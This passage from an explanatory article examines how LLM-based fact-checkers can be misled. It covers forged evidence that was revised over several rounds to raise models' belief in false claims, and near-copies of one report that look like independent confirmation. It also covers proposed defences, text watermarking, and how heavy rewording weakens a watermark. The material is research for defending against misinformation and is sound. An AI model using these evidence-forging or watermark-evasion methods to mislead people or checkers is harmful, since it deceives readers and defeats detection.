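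Newer models may score higher, but they can't find coverage that doesn't exist. LiveFact's events were real, so evidence about them accumulated within days. An invented event may never receive independent coverage, so the result depends on how the checker treats missing evidence. In *NewsBench*, raters mark a claim false only if evidence clearly contradicts it and true otherwise, so an invented event could pass. Under *OpenFC*'s rule, the verdict would be "not enough information". A newsroom that sent every story without independent coverage to a human reviewer would catch more inventions, but it would also delay accurate scoops.

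### Forged evidence

An attacker can fill that gap with fabricated evidence. In *The Facade of Truth*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how much such evidence can change a model's beliefs. They had GPT-4.1 produce 4,800 false claims from real news articles in eight fields, at three levels of subtlety. LLMs then invented supporting evidence, such as expert statements and leaked reports, and revised it over several rounds to make it harder to disprove. Seven LLMs rated their belief in each claim from 1 (strongly disbelieve) to 5 (strongly believe).

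These are average ratings for the subtlest claims.

| Model | No evidence | First draft of forged evidence | After three rounds of revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.94 | 1.72 | 3.91 |
| GPT-3.5 | 2.39 | 2.27 | 4.07 |
| Llama3-8B | 2.00 | 1.79 | 3.39 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 2.56 | 2.68 | 3.85 |
| Qwen-turbo, with reasoning | 2.03 | 2.15 | 4.05 |
| Qwen-turbo, without reasoning | 2.09 | 2.23 | 3.36 |

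The first drafts of the forged evidence had little effect, and lowered some models' belief ratings. The revised evidence raised every model's rating. Wan and colleagues report an average increase of 93.0 percent, but percentages are hard to interpret on a scale that starts at 1. GPT-5's rating rose by about 2 points out of a possible 4. A single piece of revised evidence raised it by 85 percent. The forged evidence also changed 29 percent of GPT-5's answers to 800 requests for advice, sometimes from waiting for confirmation to acting at once.

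Reasoning made Qwen-turbo easier to mislead. Wan and colleagues suggest that a reasoning model does more to build a coherent case from whatever premises it receives.

The models saw only forged evidence, while a web search would often return genuine reports as well. The results therefore apply best to breaking news and obscure subjects, where a search may find little besides the forgery. Human experts judged 89.5 percent of the forged items they reviewed to be credible, so people make this mistake too.

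The proposed defence, Deceptive Intent Shielding, has a second LLM describe what the evidence seems designed to make the reader believe, and places that description before the evidence as a warning. When GPT-4.1 wrote the warnings, GPT-5's rating for the subtlest claims fell from 3.91 to 2.81, which undid a little over half of the damage. But GPT-4.1 had also written the forgeries. The rating fell only to 3.37 when GPT-5 wrote the warnings, and to 3.51 when Qwen2.5-72B wrote them.

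To show that intent is recognisable, Wan and colleagues had GPT-5 classify the forged items, and it labelled about 99 percent as supporting their claims. But genuine evidence also supports its claim, so this result doesn't show that intent distinguishes forged evidence from genuine evidence. Because the main tests contain only false claims, we don't know how often the warnings would make a model distrust good evidence.

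### Copies that look like confirmation

Journalists look for a second independent source before trusting a report, but five articles may all repeat a single source. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) found that at least 18.9 percent of 200,000 English news articles had a near-copy at another outlet. Most of this copying was ordinary, such as wire stories or articles shared between newspapers with the same owner. A checker therefore can't treat duplication as a sign of deceit, but it should not count the same report twice.

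To test whether models do this, Metales and colleagues wrote 80 false claims about invented people, so that the models couldn't rely on memory. They presented each claim in one report, in three identical reports from different invented outlets, and in the same three reports with a note saying that all three came from one wire story. The table shows the share of false claims that each model accepted.

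| Model | One report | Three copies | Three copies with the note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 6% | 71% | 74% |
| phi4 (14B) | 21% | 90% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% |

Copies made the two smaller models much more likely to accept a claim, and the note had no significant effect on them. Gemini Flash accepted nearly everything after one report. Gemini Pro responded too strongly to the note and also rejected all the true claims about invented people.

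The proposed defence groups copied reports into chains and shows the model only the earliest report from each. Comparing the texts finds ordinary reprints, but it missed every article that an LLM had reworded, so a rewriting attack works on the evidence too. Metales and colleagues therefore compared what the reports mention:

novelty = names, figures and quotations missing from the earlier report / all those in the later report.

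If a later report mentions ten such items and only two are new, its novelty is 0.2. A report that scores below 0.4 counts as a copy. An independent reporter usually adds more new items, such as another witness.

The test used real news articles with true and false claims inserted. Each cell shows the share of claims accepted, first with all reports visible and then with one report per chain.

| Claims | phi4 | Llama 3.2 |
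|---|---|---|
| False, in reprints | 57% → 9% | 56% → 7% |
| False, in reworded copies | 67% → 14% | 62% → 9% |
| False, in reworded copies with invented details | 67% → 34% | 62% → 25% |
| False, from two outlets that coordinate without copying | 62% → 61% | 30% → 30% |
| True | 51% → 49% | 34% → 24% |

The first row overstates how well the defence works, because the test used reprints found by the same text comparison that the defence relies on. The defence still worked well against reworded copies, though it lowered Llama's score on true claims by 10 points. It is weaker on ordinary journalism. When reporters had worked from the same source, the novelty test marked only 17 percent of their articles as related, because reporters add their own details.

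Two outlets that agree on a lie and write it up separately defeat the method completely. Metales and colleagues suggest checking ownership, agency credits, publication times and shared errors, as journalists already do.

### Signals that don't depend on wording

Some of those clues are part of a wider set of signals about where a text came from and how it spread, none of which shows that a story is true.

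| Signal | What it can show | Who must cooperate | What an uncooperative writer can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher's record | How reliable a site has been | Independent raters | Start a new site, imitate a trusted one or place an article in one |
| Pattern of spread | Whether accounts are sharing a story in an unusual way | The platform that holds the data | Recruit real people to share it |
| Watermark | That a particular company's model probably helped to write the text | The model's maker, and whoever can test for the mark | Use an unmarked model or reword heavily |
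| Signed provenance | Who signed a file, and that nobody has changed it since | The signer, and software that checks signatures | Leave the file unsigned, or sign a false story |

NewsGuard's journalists already score news sites from 0 to 100, and *MEDIAREF* (2026) offers a public store of material for background checks on outlets. An outlet's good record makes its next article more likely to be accurate, but it can't show whether that particular article is accurate. Choosing sources by reputation can also look partisan. The search-enabled GPT models that DeVerna and colleagues tested mostly cited highly rated sites, but those sites had left-leaning audiences, which may lead some readers to reject the models' verdicts.

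Spread is different because it depends on readers. Xu and colleagues mention earlier research that looked for anomalies in how stories moved through networks. Such evidence takes time to appear, so it can help a platform decide whether to slow a story down, but not an editor deciding whether to publish it.

A text watermark is a pattern in a model's choice of words. Stellman (2026), in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)*, explains a method called the green list. In a simple version, a secret key marks half the possible next words green at each step, and the model slightly favours green words when several would fit. A person who doesn't know the key uses green words about half the time. For a text of T words, G of them green,

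z = (G − T/2) / √(T/4)

measures how unusual the count is. If 120 of 200 words are green, z is 2.8, a level that about 0.3 percent of human texts would reach by chance. With the same share in 800 words, z is 5.7, and the chance is below one in ten million. If someone replaced half the words in the shorter text, the expected green count would fall to 110 and z to 1.4, which about 9 percent of human texts would reach. So length helps and rewording hurts, as with other origin detectors. Raschka notes that heavy rephrasing can remove Claude's watermark, at some risk to the quality of the text.

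Claude's text is watermarked with a version of Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, according to Campus Technology's *Anthropic Adding Invisible Watermarks to Claude-Generated Text* (2026). The watermark shows that Claude was probably involved, but not how much it contributed. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warns that it could appear on a press release that a person drafted and Claude only tidied up. Most editors can't test for it because, as Stellman explains, AI companies tightly control their detectors and keys.

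Digital signatures suit images and other files better than articles. A signer uses a private key to produce a code that anyone can check, and any change to the file makes the check fail. But plain text has no room for metadata, as Free Press Journal points out, so the signature is lost when someone copies an article's words into a post. Signatures could still help against fake versions of trusted news sites if the real outlet signs everything it publishes and readers' software warns them when a signature is missing.

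### What the EU now requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required machine-readable marking of AI output, including text, since 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply. iMagazine's *AI Act od dziś z nowymi obowiązkami* (2026) reported that day that the duty had taken effect for them. The code is voluntary. Anthropic has signed it and promises in *How Claude marks AI-generated content* to include marking in every Claude model launched in the EU since 2 August. The marks apply worldwide.

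Many short texts will carry no watermark. Uuk (2026) reports in *The Watermarking Era* that the code's drafters discussed a threshold of 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words, with AI companies because watermarking can harm the quality of very short texts. Most headlines, captions and brief posts are shorter than that.

Whoever publishes AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest has a separate duty to label it. The duty lapses after genuine human review if someone takes legal responsibility for the publication, as the law firm Barnes & Thornburg explains. An honest newsroom that edits AI drafts therefore needs no label, and a propagandist is unlikely to add one, so readers can conclude very little from a missing label. The hidden marks should be more useful against careless mass producers, such as the operators of the French AI news sites, if platforms get access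 to the detectors.

### What each attack costs

Changing the wording costs almost nothing, since a model can disguise a text in seconds and an attacker who fails can try again.

An LLM can also forge evidence in a few rounds of work. Putting that evidence on sites that a checker will find and treat as separate costs more. When three copies came from a single outlet, Llama 3.2 accepted none of the false claims and phi4 accepted 62 percent, compared with 71 and 90 percent when the copies came from three outlets. An attacker therefore gains from owning several sites, which many people can afford. The operators behind most of the French AI news sites have more than 25 each on average and fund them with advertising.

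A good reputation usually takes years of accurate reporting to build, and one exposed forgery can ruin it. Attackers can avoid some of that work by buying an existing name, as the three Australian brothers did. They can also place articles in other people's outlets, as did the campaign that OpenAI attributed to users in Iran. Fooling an editor still takes more effort than setting up another website, so a checker that gives more weight to established outlets makes an attack harder. But such a checker also gives less weight to a new local site that is the first to report something true.
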